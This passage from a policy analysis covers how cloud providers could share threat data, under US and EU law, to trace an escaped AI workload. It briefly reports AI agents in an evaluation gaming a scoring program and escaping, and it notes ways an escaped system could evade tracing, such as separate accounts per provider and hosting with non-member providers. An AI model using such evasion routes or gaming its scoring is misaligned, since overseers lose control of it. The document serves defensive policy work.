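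Nobody could centrally switch off an escaped AI system that had no operator. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation within six hours of its alert because it controlled all the machines the models ran on. But its staff did not find and shut down another version of a model from the same family until July 29, ten days after the alert, although that version was inside OpenAI's own network, which the company could search freely. Several cloud providers, each searching only its own records, should expect to miss some parts of an escaped system for longer than ten days.

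Such a system might also leave fewer traces than the July agents, which put much of their effort into fooling a scoring program and left large amounts of material on public sites. A workload that tried to keep companies from matching their records could use a separate account and separate credentials at each one. The providers would then depend on traffic between the workload's parts to trace it, and one company that did not keep its flow records or did not answer messages could stop the trace.

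## Whether enough providers take part

One uncooperative provider can stop a trace, so finding the whole workload depends on which providers join a sharing scheme and what they do as members. Banks, energy companies and government agencies have pooled threat data for more than 25 years, and their experience shows that a scheme with many members can have very few that contribute data.

### What a sharing center does

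In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to form ISACs, and financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the next year. Its members include banks, insurers and payment companies, and larger firms pay higher dues. After an attack, a member can send the center the addresses, file hashes and methods involved. The center's analysts compare the report with others and pass it on to the rest of the members.

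A bank may not want its customers or competitors to learn that somebody broke in, so the center lets members submit reports without their names. Recipients know that a report came from a member, which gives them some reason to trust it, but they don't know which member sent it. This would work less well for cloud providers. Thousands of banks might have received the same phishing email, but only a handful of companies could have sent a warning about 16 GPUs rented with a stolen key. Cloud A's analysts would also have questions for the sender, and the center would have to relay the questions and answers.

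Senders control what happens next with the traffic light protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use. The choice of label would matter in the invented example:

| Label | Who may have the information | Effect if Cloud B used it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it | Cloud A's analyst could not tell the colleagues who search the logs |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | Cloud A could search, but could not tell Cloud C |
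| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Cloud A could also warn its customers, one of whom is the operator |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not the public | Every provider in the scheme could search |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The operator could read it too |

AMBER suits a security firm whose clients need protection, but a cloud provider's clients include the suspected tenant. Cloud B would do better to use AMBER+STRICT and add written permission to pass the indicators to other members.

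Two standards let computers handle indicators without anyone retyping them. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a method for delivering those descriptions over an encrypted web connection. In STIX, the coordinator's address would appear as a pattern such as [ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.7'], with dates, a confidence score and a traffic light label. Cloud A's software would collect the entry from a TAXII server and could start searching at once.

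STIX was designed mainly for defending networks and fits tracing imperfectly. An indicator can carry a "valid until" date, after which a firewall should stop blocking the address, but a tracing program should keep expired entries as evidence. Cloud B would need to send the times of use as a record of what it observed. STIX also lacks a built-in data type for SSH keys, though it has types for addresses, files, domain names and certificates. Companies can define an extra type, but it will only help if they all adopt the same one before they need it.

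### A government exchange that lost most of its members

The longest public record of participation comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2016. A company or agency signs an agreement and connects a server that sends and receives indicators in real time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs AIS, removes the sender's identity. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The report's totals include both indicators and defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack.

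| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
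| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. In an earlier review quoted by The Record, the inspector general blamed the fall partly on the agency's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members that supply data. The number of indicators shared dropped mostly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing in 2022 over security concerns that the review did not specify.

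The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of this company's indicators twice. Without the company's indicators, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not much more than the year before.

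The other participants' reasons for leaving are less clear. The inspector general's staff asked 135 of them for their views, and only ten replied, all private organizations. Those ten found AIS useful, but satisfied members are more likely to answer such a request than members who have lost interest.

CISA officials gave further reasons. Participants could handle the number of indicators but had trouble picking out those relevant to their industry. Some had little storage on the devices that check traffic, so they ignored unsorted lists. Security vendors supported the latest versions of STIX and TAXII inconsistently, and some participants could not load the data into their tools. Quality was a problem even when membership was near its peak. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber* (2024) reports that the information shared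 in 2019 and 2020 was not always good enough to identify and stop threats.

AIS broadcasts millions of indicators to organizations that may never meet the threats in question. A provider tracing a workload would send perhaps five indicators to a few dozen companies and ask each for an answer, so recipients would have far less to sort through. But tracing would depend more on individual participants. If AIS loses a large contributor, the others still have their own data, whereas nobody else can supply the missing records if the provider that hosts the coordinator leaves a tracing scheme.

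### Why companies take more than they give

Preparing an indicator takes an analyst's time, and often a lawyer's. Sharing it can also reveal that the sender has had a breach, or how the sender detects intruders. The DHS Office of Inspector General found federal agencies reluctant to share for both reasons. Some did not want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, and some would share within the government but not with everyone in the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program. Others thought they had nothing new to offer. Companies have the same reasons to hold back, and their competitors are among the recipients.

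Free-riding would be a problem even if sharing carried no such risk. Suppose that sending an indicator costs a company *c* and is worth *b* to each of the other *n* − 1 members. The group gains whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*, but the sender receives none of the benefit. With 20 members, a cost of $2,000 and a benefit of $500 each, the others gain $9,500 and the sender loses $2,000. A company that considers only its own costs and benefits will use the other members' indicators and send none.

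The usual remedy is to make access depend on contributions. A company then has reason to contribute as long as a year's membership is worth more to it than the required contributions cost. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, requires its members to supply a minimum amount of data, which it scores. That suits companies whose business is finding threats, but it would exclude a small host that finds one a year. Rules about quantity can also encourage members to send useless data.

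The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes another solution, which energy companies use. In a Department of Energy program, devices at the edge of participants' networks collect indicators and share them automatically. Companies have to accept the device first, but after that nobody has to decide each time whether to contribute.

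Tracing a workload puts most of the burden on the recipient of a warning, whereas in an ordinary ISAC the sender does the work and the recipients benefit. Cloud B has already examined the architecture firm's machines for its own reasons, so sending what it found takes little extra work. Cloud A has to search its logs and investigate a tenant, and it may lose a paying customer. Recipients are therefore tempted to accept warnings without investigating them thoroughly.

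A tracing scheme would work better if it required members to answer requests rather than contribute indicators. Each member could promise to search for any validly signed request within, say, four hours and to reply even when it found nothing. A "no match" reply is useful because the other members then know where not to look. Members could see how often each company answered late, and suspend one that repeatedly failed to answer.

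### What the 2015 Act protects

US law encourages this cooperation but does not require it. The 2015 Act's central section, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, lets a company monitor its own systems and the information on them. It also lets the company exchange "cyber threat indicators" with any other company to protect systems or information, whatever other laws say. A separate clause deals with antitrust law. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender sets, which would give Cloud B's traffic light label some legal force.

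Under the section, sharing an indicator also gives nobody a right to similar information in return. Companies that want to require each other to contribute or to answer requests have to write that into their own agreement.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that followed the Act's rules. It creates no duty to share an indicator, warn anyone or act on a warning, so Cloud A could ignore Cloud B's message without breaking this law.

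The Act's liability protection has limits. A company needs written consent to monitor somebody else's system. A tenant's virtual machine runs on the provider's hardware, but the tenant controls its operating system, so a court might treat the machine as either company's system. Flow records and control logs are safer to search because the provider makes them itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists protective actions among the activities that the Act shields from liability. But the Act's liability section mentions only monitoring, sharing and receiving, so a provider that switches off the wrong tenant might not be protected.

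### Lapses and the dispute in the Senate

Congress authorized the Act for ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, a funding bill revived it on November 12 and extended it to January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days. President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that ran to September 30, 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension, to December 11.

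A ten-year renewal depends on the annual defense bill. Starks reported in early November that the House version included one but the Senate version did not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts the government's dealings with social media companies. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says his amendment would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten those companies.

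Paul mainly objects to the agency CISA, which he accuses of pressing platforms to remove posts during the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law of the same initials. The Act does not concern social media posts, and Trump administration officials have also asked for a simple renewal. Still, Paul's objection resembles Douek's worry about joint systems for removing speech, and a cloud scheme that the government could influence would probably meet the same opposition.

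The lapses give some evidence about how much the law matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchange of threat information might collapse without the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short extensions. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more if they already did.

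Daniel's experience counts against the business groups' strongest claim, that companies will stop sharing if the law lapses. But he is one observer, and his members already had contracts and habits of sharing. Cloud providers would be starting something new, and he thinks the uncertainty has hurt that kind of sharing. A company is unlikely to build a tracing system around a law that may expire in a few months.

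### An AI system that pays its bills

Even a permanent Act might not cover the workload that providers most want to find. The Act protects the sharing of information needed to describe or identify a "cybersecurity threat" or a security weakness. The U.S. Code defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that only break a consumer contract.

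Nothing in that definition depends on whether a human is in control. The question is what the AI system does, or how it came to be where it is:

| Situation | Is it a "cybersecurity threat"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rents GPUs with a stolen key | Yes | Somebody is using a customer's account without permission |
| The AI system pays for its machines and uses them to break into other companies | Yes | The definition covers harm to any system, not only the provider's |
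| The AI system copied itself out of its developer's network and now pays for its machines | Probably | The escape breached the developer's security, and an indicator may describe the data taken |
| The AI system opened its accounts under false names but attacks nobody | Doubtful | It deceived the provider, but the machines work as intended |
| Nobody controls the AI system, but it pays honestly and does lawful work | Probably not | It makes no unauthorized effort to harm a system |
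| The AI system only publishes political opinions from machines it pays for | Probably not | The First Amendment may protect the activity |

To share in the doubtful case, a provider would have to point to some likely harm to a system, and a false name on an account is weak evidence of that. A lawyer who favored sharing could stress the words "may result in" and argue that an AI system that hides its identity might be preparing an attack, and that the provider would not have rented it machines if it had known the truth. The exclusion for consumer contracts might not apply, since most cloud contracts are with businesses, but an action outside the exclusion is not automatically a threat.

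The third row is the most useful for tracing. The Act counts the harm caused by an incident, including a description of the stolen data, as a cyber threat indicator. The hash of a stolen model file fits this definition well. A developer that had lost control of a model could therefore send its hash to every cloud provider and have fairly strong protection under the Act, even if the model had done nothing wrong since its escape. This would not apply to a model that anyone may download, because nothing would have been stolen.

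Providers often will not know which row of the table applies to them. For example, Cloud A sees an unfamiliar company with a prepaid card, and only Cloud B knows about the stolen key. If Cloud B's message explains how the operator got the GPUs, Cloud A's lawyers can see why the Act applies. If the message only lists addresses, they have to guess whether it does.

Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on another model's answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and suggests that Congress could broaden the definitions. For tracing, the most useful threat to add would be an AI system that operates without the permission of anyone legally responsible for it. This would need careful wording, because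 a loose definition could let companies exchange data about any customer whose AI agent they disliked.

### Who would have to join

The three largest clouds are those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By common industry estimates, they accounted for a little over 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. An agreement among three companies is relatively easy to reach, but it would leave many places to hide:

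| Group | Examples | What a workload could keep there | What might bring the group in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clouds | AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Any part | Legal certainty; their security teams already know one another |
| Specialist GPU clouds | CoreWeave, RunPod | Copies of the model | Demands from the AI developers who are their big customers |
| Small hosts | Thousands of companies that own or resell servers | The coordinator and helper programs | A center that does most of the work for them |
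| Providers outside the United States | Hetzner in Germany, OVHcloud in France, Alibaba Cloud in China | Any part | Their own national laws and cybersecurity agencies |

Suppose a workload has parts at three providers, and each part is equally likely to be on any unit of the world's cloud capacity. If the members of a scheme hold a share *s* of that capacity, the chance that all three parts are at member companies is about *s*³. That is 22 percent when *s* is 0.6, 73 percent when it is 0.9 and 97 percent when it is 0.99. A workload's operator who knows which companies are members can prevent this by placing one part with a provider outside the scheme.

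The search is still useful when some providers have not joined. If the coordinator is at a small host that is not a member, the coordinator's address still appears in Cloud B's flow records. Members would know that part of the workload ran at that host, but not which tenant ran it. They could ask the host for help or, if it refused, block traffic to that address when they shut down the other parts. Many small companies also resell machines they rent from a larger cloud. In that case, the larger cloud can find the machine but needs the reseller to identify the customer.

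A coordinator is easier to hide than a large model, because almost any host can run a coordinator but far fewer companies rent out GPUs powerful enough for a large model. A scheme that included most of those companies could cut a workload off from the GPUs it needs, even if nobody found the coordinator. This would work less well for small models, which can run on a home gaming computer.

Specialist GPU clouds should therefore be the first to join after the three largest providers, but they may be less prepared. The Atlantic Council warns that the shortage of AI chips may lead customers to value quick access to computing power over security. A provider that can rent out every GPU it owns also has little commercial reason to investigate who is using them. The Atlantic Council describes a framework from ONUG, an industry group, that gives cloud providers a common format for security notices,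 but using it is voluntary.

The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reports that the Treasury Department loads the indicators it receives into its security software and searches past records for signs of them. Cloud A would have to do the same. A small host may have neither the software nor the records, so a center might have to provide both. The platform that joined AIS in 2024 passes on data that its own customers contribute. Similarly, one company that manages security for hundreds of small hosts could connect them all, which might be easier than connecting each one separately.

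### Whether governments could make them join

A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have dealt with part of the problem by requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those using free trials. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether it still intends to. President Biden's order on AI, the basis for the reporting duty, is no longer in force.

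The identity checks are based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The order also directed officials to recommend ways to encourage cloud providers to share information about abuse with one another, which is close to what tracing requires. The proposed rule covers what each provider must collect and what it must report to the government, so Cloud C would not have learned about Cloud B's stolen key through it.

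The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require cloud providers, among others, to share threat information under the 2015 Act. The U.S. Code already defines a cloud service provider using NIST's description of cloud computing, so the requirement would probably cover small hosts that rent out machines on demand as well as Amazon.

A reporting mandate can fail to help with tracing. A 2022 law requires companies in critical industries to report serious incidents and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service contrasts these occasional, one-way reports with the continuous exchange that the 2015 Act allows. A report helps Cloud A only if an official recognizes its importance and passes it on before the logs expire.

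Foreign providers are harder to reach by either route. The 2015 Act cannot protect a German host from a lawsuit in Germany, and an American company may hesitate to send indicators to a Chinese competitor that might pass them to its government. AIS includes some foreign companies and government partners, so cross-border cooperation is possible, at least among friendly countries. An operator can still rent from a host that advertises that it refuses to answer complaints. Other providers would have to treat that host like any other outsider, recording its addresses and deciding whether to block them.

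### Channels between AI companies

AI developers have their own sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed it. The members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

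The owners of the three largest clouds are therefore already members, but as developers of AI models. Model safety staff at Google or Microsoft may not be able to search the flow records of cloud tenants, and the agreement does not clearly cover a tenant's addresses or keys. Specialist GPU clouds were not members. Neither were Hugging Face and Modal, which held much of the evidence in July 2026, so the agreement gave OpenAI no direct channel to them.

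An ISAC for AI could have a wider membership. The White House called for one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and in March 2026 the Atlantic Council was still recommending that the government create it. Under the Council's proposal, DHS would run it with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber director. It would bring together companies, universities and government, and collect information about threats to AI systems, flaws in models and ways of exploiting them.

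That plan treats AI mainly as something to protect. A center built on it might warn developers about a new way to steal a model but be unable to ask cloud providers where the stolen copy is running. To support tracing, it would have to admit GPU clouds and other hosts as full members, and the staff representing them would need authority to search account records and logs. It would also need a smaller group of members for sharing sensitive data, because Cloud B is unlikely to send a tenant's details to every member university and software company.

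## Lantern and the privacy law on sharing account data

A cloud provider that sends a competitor details of a tenant's account risks breaking a privacy law or a promise to its customers. Companies in the child-safety program Lantern take a similar risk when they exchange usernames and email addresses. Google, Microsoft and Twitch, Amazon's video service, have all taken part, so the owners of the three largest clouds have some experience with such exchanges. But account details made up less than 1 percent of the signals members shared in 2025, and privacy law is probably only one reason.

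### How Lantern works

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* lists what a company needs before it can join: published rules against child abuse, a privacy policy that tells users when it may share their information, an appeals process, and staff who can investigate signals by hand. The company must also have a legal basis for sharing data. Existing members review the application, and the newcomer signs a contract with all of them. Members then work like this:

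1. A member finds child abuse on its service, acts against the account or file, and reports it to the authorities if it is illegal.
2. An employee checks the evidence and uploads a signal, with at least one tag from a shared list of types of abuse.
3. Other members search the signals or download them.
4. A member that finds a match investigates it, and acts only if the user has broken that member's own rules.
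5. The member can then report the result and comment on the signal's quality.

Some signals, such as hashes, URLs and keywords, describe content. Others describe an incident through account details such as the email address or username of somebody a member has caught. According to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), signals may also include a name, date of birth or gender. They may not include passport or social security numbers, or information about a person's job or education.

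Lantern itself never blocks an account automatically. But BSR warned in 2023 that some members might act on signals without checking them first.

Members exchange signals on ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built and lets Lantern use for free. The Tech Coalition decides who gets access, but it depends on Meta for technical changes, and BSR thought this might limit the coalition's independence. If cloud providers ran a tracing scheme on AWS or Google Cloud, the host's competitors would depend on it in a similar way.

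Most members also use ThreatExchange by hand. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* shows that five of the 31 members had connected their own software to it, 22 used its web pages, and four had not finished setting up. Manual use is tolerable when an offender keeps a username for months, but would be a poor way to find a coordinator that moves every six hours.

Members can find accounts without receiving any account details. During Lantern's two-year pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared URLs that it had already removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta investigated activity connected with those URLs on its own services and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The coordinator's address would work the same way in the invented workload, because Cloud B could send it without naming anyone.

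### Why members share so few account details

Lantern's membership has grown every year, but the number of account details has fallen. The figures below come from its three annual reports, including the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | To the end of 2023, with the pilot | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at year's end | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Signals shared | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
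| URLs | 277,197 | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 299,902 | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 36,197 | 367 | 32,729 |
| Account details | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Account details as a share of signals | 20.1% | 17.8% | 0.7% |
| Accounts that members acted against | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| URLs that members acted against | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that members acted against | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

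Members shared 87 percent fewer account details in 2025 than in 2024, while the total number of signals more than tripled. Members removed only 453 account details in 2025, too few to explain the fall. The Tech Coalition acknowledges the decline but gives no cause for it. It wants members to send several pieces of data about each offender.

One likely reason is effort, since a company can upload thousands of URLs or hashes from an existing list, while an account detail normally comes from an investigation into one person. In 2024 the Tech Coalition also began to favor small, good-quality uploads over large ones. It does not publish figures for individual members, so outsiders cannot tell whether one large contributor stopped, as happened in the US government's indicator exchange.

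Privacy is another likely reason. Some members told BSR that sharing users' personal data might conflict with their own privacy policies, and some companies' lawyers advised against using Lantern. These objections apply far more to an email address than to the hash of an illegal picture. But the lawyers were already raising them in 2023, when members had shared many account details, so the objections do not explain why that number later fell.

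Members still rely on account details when they have little else to share. Account details made up 96 percent of the 2025 signals about grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child, because there may be no illegal file to hash. File-sharing services, the members most like cloud providers, supplied at least 2,921 account details about people who distribute abuse material. That was 42 percent of all account details shared that year, so a company that stores customers' files can still share account details.

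Account details may also be more useful when fewer companies receive them. In a 2024 test, one member sent usernames directly to another, which acted against 73.5 percent of the accounts. Lantern now lets a member choose who receives a signal. A cloud provider could similarly send a tenant's details only to the companies whose machines that tenant had contacted.

Members acted against more than four times as many accounts in 2025 as the number of account details they shared. Some of those cases will have started with older signals, or involved one offender with several accounts, but others probably started with a URL, as in the MEGA case.

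Members acted against 69 percent fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024, although there were more signals and 26 companies reported results, up from 10. Part of the 2024 total may come from new members checking years of old signals for the first time, which at least one company did. The Tech Coalition treats all these totals as minimums, because reporting is voluntary.

### BSR's warnings and the Tech Coalition's reply

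BSR assessed Lantern between April and August 2023. It thought that Lantern could fill an important gap in child protection, but that sharing could also add to the privacy risks of each company's own investigations.

Members told BSR that they often could not understand or trust a signal without more context on the case. To supply it, senders might collect and share more of their users' private messages. A cloud provider would face the same pressure, though a short note such as "rented with a stolen key" would often be enough.

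BSR also worried about people breaking into the database. A leak could expose someone to vigilantes, and nobody could make the information private again. BSR made 19 recommendations, including time limits on keeping personal data, technical barriers to downloading signals in bulk, and outside audits. The Tech Coalition replied that it had carried out nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It had set time limits, but promised only to explore audits and access for researchers. Most outside scrutiny still comes from a consultancy that the Tech Coalition chose.

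Two later developments bear out BSR's concerns. In 2024, three members told the Tech Coalition that they had received requests for information related to Lantern, and the Tech Coalition adopted a policy of rejecting government requests whenever possible.

Lantern's scope has also widened. In 2023 its rules excluded all information about children except hashes of abuse images. By 2025 members could share details of minors who abuse other children, with extra checks and usually only with the company concerned. The change was reasonable, but a tracing scheme for cloud providers would probably face similar requests to expand.

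### What US law allows

The main U.S. privacy law on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986. It distinguishes the contents of customers' communications from records about the customers, such as names and connection times. The table summarizes the rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) that matter for tracing. PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, updated in April 2026, describes the same basic bans.

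| | To another company | To a US government body |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Allowed | Only with the customer's consent, to protect the provider's own rights or property, in an emergency, or under a legal order |
| Contents | Only with consent, or to protect the provider's own rights or property | The same exceptions as for records; also to police, if the provider came across the contents by accident and they appear to concern a crime |

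Cloud B may therefore give Cloud A a tenant's name, billing details and connection times without a court order or the tenant's consent. Unlike the 2015 Act, this permission has no expiry date, which may be one reason Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance saw so little change during the year of short extensions.

The rules on contents are harder to apply, because Congress wrote them for email and remote data processing. A cautious lawyer would treat the files on a rented machine as contents. The architecture firm can consent to their disclosure because it is Cloud B's customer, even though an intruder put some of them there. Without the firm's consent, Cloud B could argue that it had to disclose the files to protect its own property, since somebody was using its GPUs with a stolen key. That exception covers only the disclosing provider's rights and property, so Cloud A could not use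 it to help Cloud B.

An identifier can be a record or part of the contents, depending on where staff found it. The coordinator's address appears both in Cloud B's flow records and in a program on the firm's disks. If staff copy it from the flow records, it is a record, and Cloud B may send it to any company. Investigators should therefore write down where they found each indicator.

The ban on disclosing contents applies to a company that provides storage or processing only if the customer has not authorized the company to read the contents for some other service. A tenant that has switched on Google's memory scanner has arguably given that authority, though a court might decide that a security scan is part of running the machine.

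Disclosure to the government is more limited. The emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious physical injury, so an AI system stealing money would not qualify, while one interfering with a hospital's equipment might. Cloud B could still report the theft of its own GPUs to the police, but Cloud A, which has lost nothing, could not simply hand its tenant's records to a government agency. A private tracing scheme would therefore be easier to run under this law than one with a government agency at its center.

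While it is in force, the 2015 Act overrides these limits for anything that counts as a cyber threat indicator. Providers would need the Act most when an indicator comes from a tenant's files or when they want to send the indicator to the government.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable human being. This includes an employee's work email address but not a company's name. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data, and also needs one to send it to anyone else.

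For threat indicators, the most likely ground is legitimate interests. The sender must have a lawful purpose and need the specific data to achieve it, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh that purpose. Recital 49, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest if the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorized access and stopping the spread of malicious code. Cloud B could probably show a lawful purpose easily, but it would still have to justify each item it sent and each company that received it.

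These arguments apply to data that the provider controls, such as account records and flow logs. A provider normally handles personal data in a tenant's files on the tenant's behalf, and the GDPR then requires it to follow the tenant's instructions. So in Europe too, Cloud B would need the architecture firm's agreement to pass on personal data from the firm's files.

Whether an IP address is personal data depends on whether its holder can find out who used it. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government for recording the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dynamic IP address was personal data for a website operator that had a lawful way to obtain the visitor's name from the internet provider. German law seemed to let operators do this through the authorities after a cyberattack. A cloud provider investigating a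 break-in is in much the same position as those operators.

The court returned to the question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that this kind of pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* (2025) explains that it matters whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person.

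Replacing names with codes does not free the sender from its duties. The Board had to tell people which parties might receive their comments, and Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the court judged this duty from the Board's viewpoint when it collected the data. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) concludes that a company that collects personal data and replaces the names must still follow data protection law when it discloses the result. Cloud B should therefore tell customers when they sign up that it may share their data with other providers for security.

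In tracing, the recipient often knows more than the sender, unlike in the Deloitte case, where the Board knew the names and Deloitte received only codes. Cloud B does not know who rents the coordinator, but Cloud A can look it up. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the court held that such a number is personal data for a recipient who can link it to a person, and indirectly for the company that supplies it. Cloud B would be wise to treat the coordinator's address as personal data, since the renter may be an individual.

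Another EU law, the 2022 cybersecurity directive NIS2, directly encourages sharing. It covers most cloud and data center companies except the smallest. Article 29 requires member states to let these companies exchange threat information voluntarily, including indicators, when this helps to prevent, detect or respond to incidents. Companies must tell their national authority when they join a sharing arrangement. Recital 121 recognizes that they may need to exchange IP addresses, domain names and email addresses, and mentions legitimate interests as a possible legal ground for doing so.

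NIS2 does not require anyone to share, and it gives companies no protection from lawsuits comparable to the 2015 Act's. It also has a gap like the Act's, because an AI system that pays its bills and harms no computer may not cause an "incident". Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further legal step, such as standard contract terms, which providers could sign in advance with the rest of a sharing agreement.

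### What cloud contracts promise

A contract may forbid sharing that the law permits. Cloud contracts typically treat everything a customer stores as confidential and let the provider disclose it only to run the service or obey the law. Account and billing details usually come under a privacy notice, which often allows sharing to prevent fraud or protect the service. That permission covers sending a competitor the coordinator's address fairly well, but not a tenant's files.

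The 2015 Act does not fully solve this problem. It leaves existing contracts in force but also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, so a provider could not be certain which provision would prevail if a customer sued for breach of confidence.

Lantern addresses privacy law by checking, before a company joins, that the company's privacy policy discloses data sharing to users. Cloud providers could add a sentence to their standard terms saying that they may exchange technical identifiers with other providers to investigate unauthorized use. Banks, hospitals and other large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so each would have to agree to the change separately.

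An innocent tenant whose details a provider shared by mistake poses a greater legal risk than a hidden operator, who is unlikely to sue because that would mean appearing in court.

### The identifiers in the three-cloud example

Suppose that all three providers operate in both the United States and the EU. Cloud B would have to consider each identifier separately:

| Identifier | Under the Stored Communications Act | Under the GDPR |
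|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's address, with times of contact | A record if it comes from flow logs; Cloud B may send it | Possibly personal data; security is a good reason to send it |
| Address from which the operator ordered the GPUs | A record; Cloud B may send it | Probably personal data; it may belong to a home, or to a proxy with many innocent users |
| Public half of the login key | A record if Cloud B stores it with the account; probably contents if staff found it on a disk | Personal data only if somebody can link it to a person |
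| Hash of the model file | Unclear; the Act does not mention hashes, so the firm's consent is safest | Usually not personal data, because it identifies a file |
| Names, phone numbers and card details on the account | Records; Cloud B may send them | Personal data if they identify an individual; hard to justify here, since they belong to the victim |
| All of the account's flow records | Records; Cloud B may send them | Hard to justify, because they include many unrelated people |
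| Other files on the disks | Contents; Cloud B needs the firm's consent or must be protecting its own property | Cloud B needs the firm's instructions for any personal data |

The coordinator's address is the most useful identifier for this search and one of the easiest to share lawfully. Sharing names and payment card details carries most of the legal risk and, in this example, would not link the three accounts.

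Cloud A can search its own records without disclosing anything, but if it replies "match", it reveals to Cloud B that one of its tenants used the coordinator's address. US law allows Cloud A to give Cloud B that record, and in the EU it could again rely on its legitimate interest in security. Cloud A does not have to name the tenant, because Cloud B has no use for the name while the search continues. Cryptographic methods could also limit what the companies learn from identifiers that do not match.

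### When nobody runs the workload

An AI system has no privacy rights under these laws. The GDPR protects human beings, and the Stored Communications Act protects customers and the people who communicate with them. Some philosophers argue that future AI systems may have interests that deserve protection, but the law would have to change to protect them. If an escaped system opened an account in the name of a nonexistent company, sharing that name would harm nobody's privacy.

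Such a workload could still contain a lot of information about people. The disks at Cloud B hold the architecture firm's drawings and perhaps its clients' home addresses. The helper programs at Cloud C send messages, so their records include the recipients, and their stored files may include the replies.

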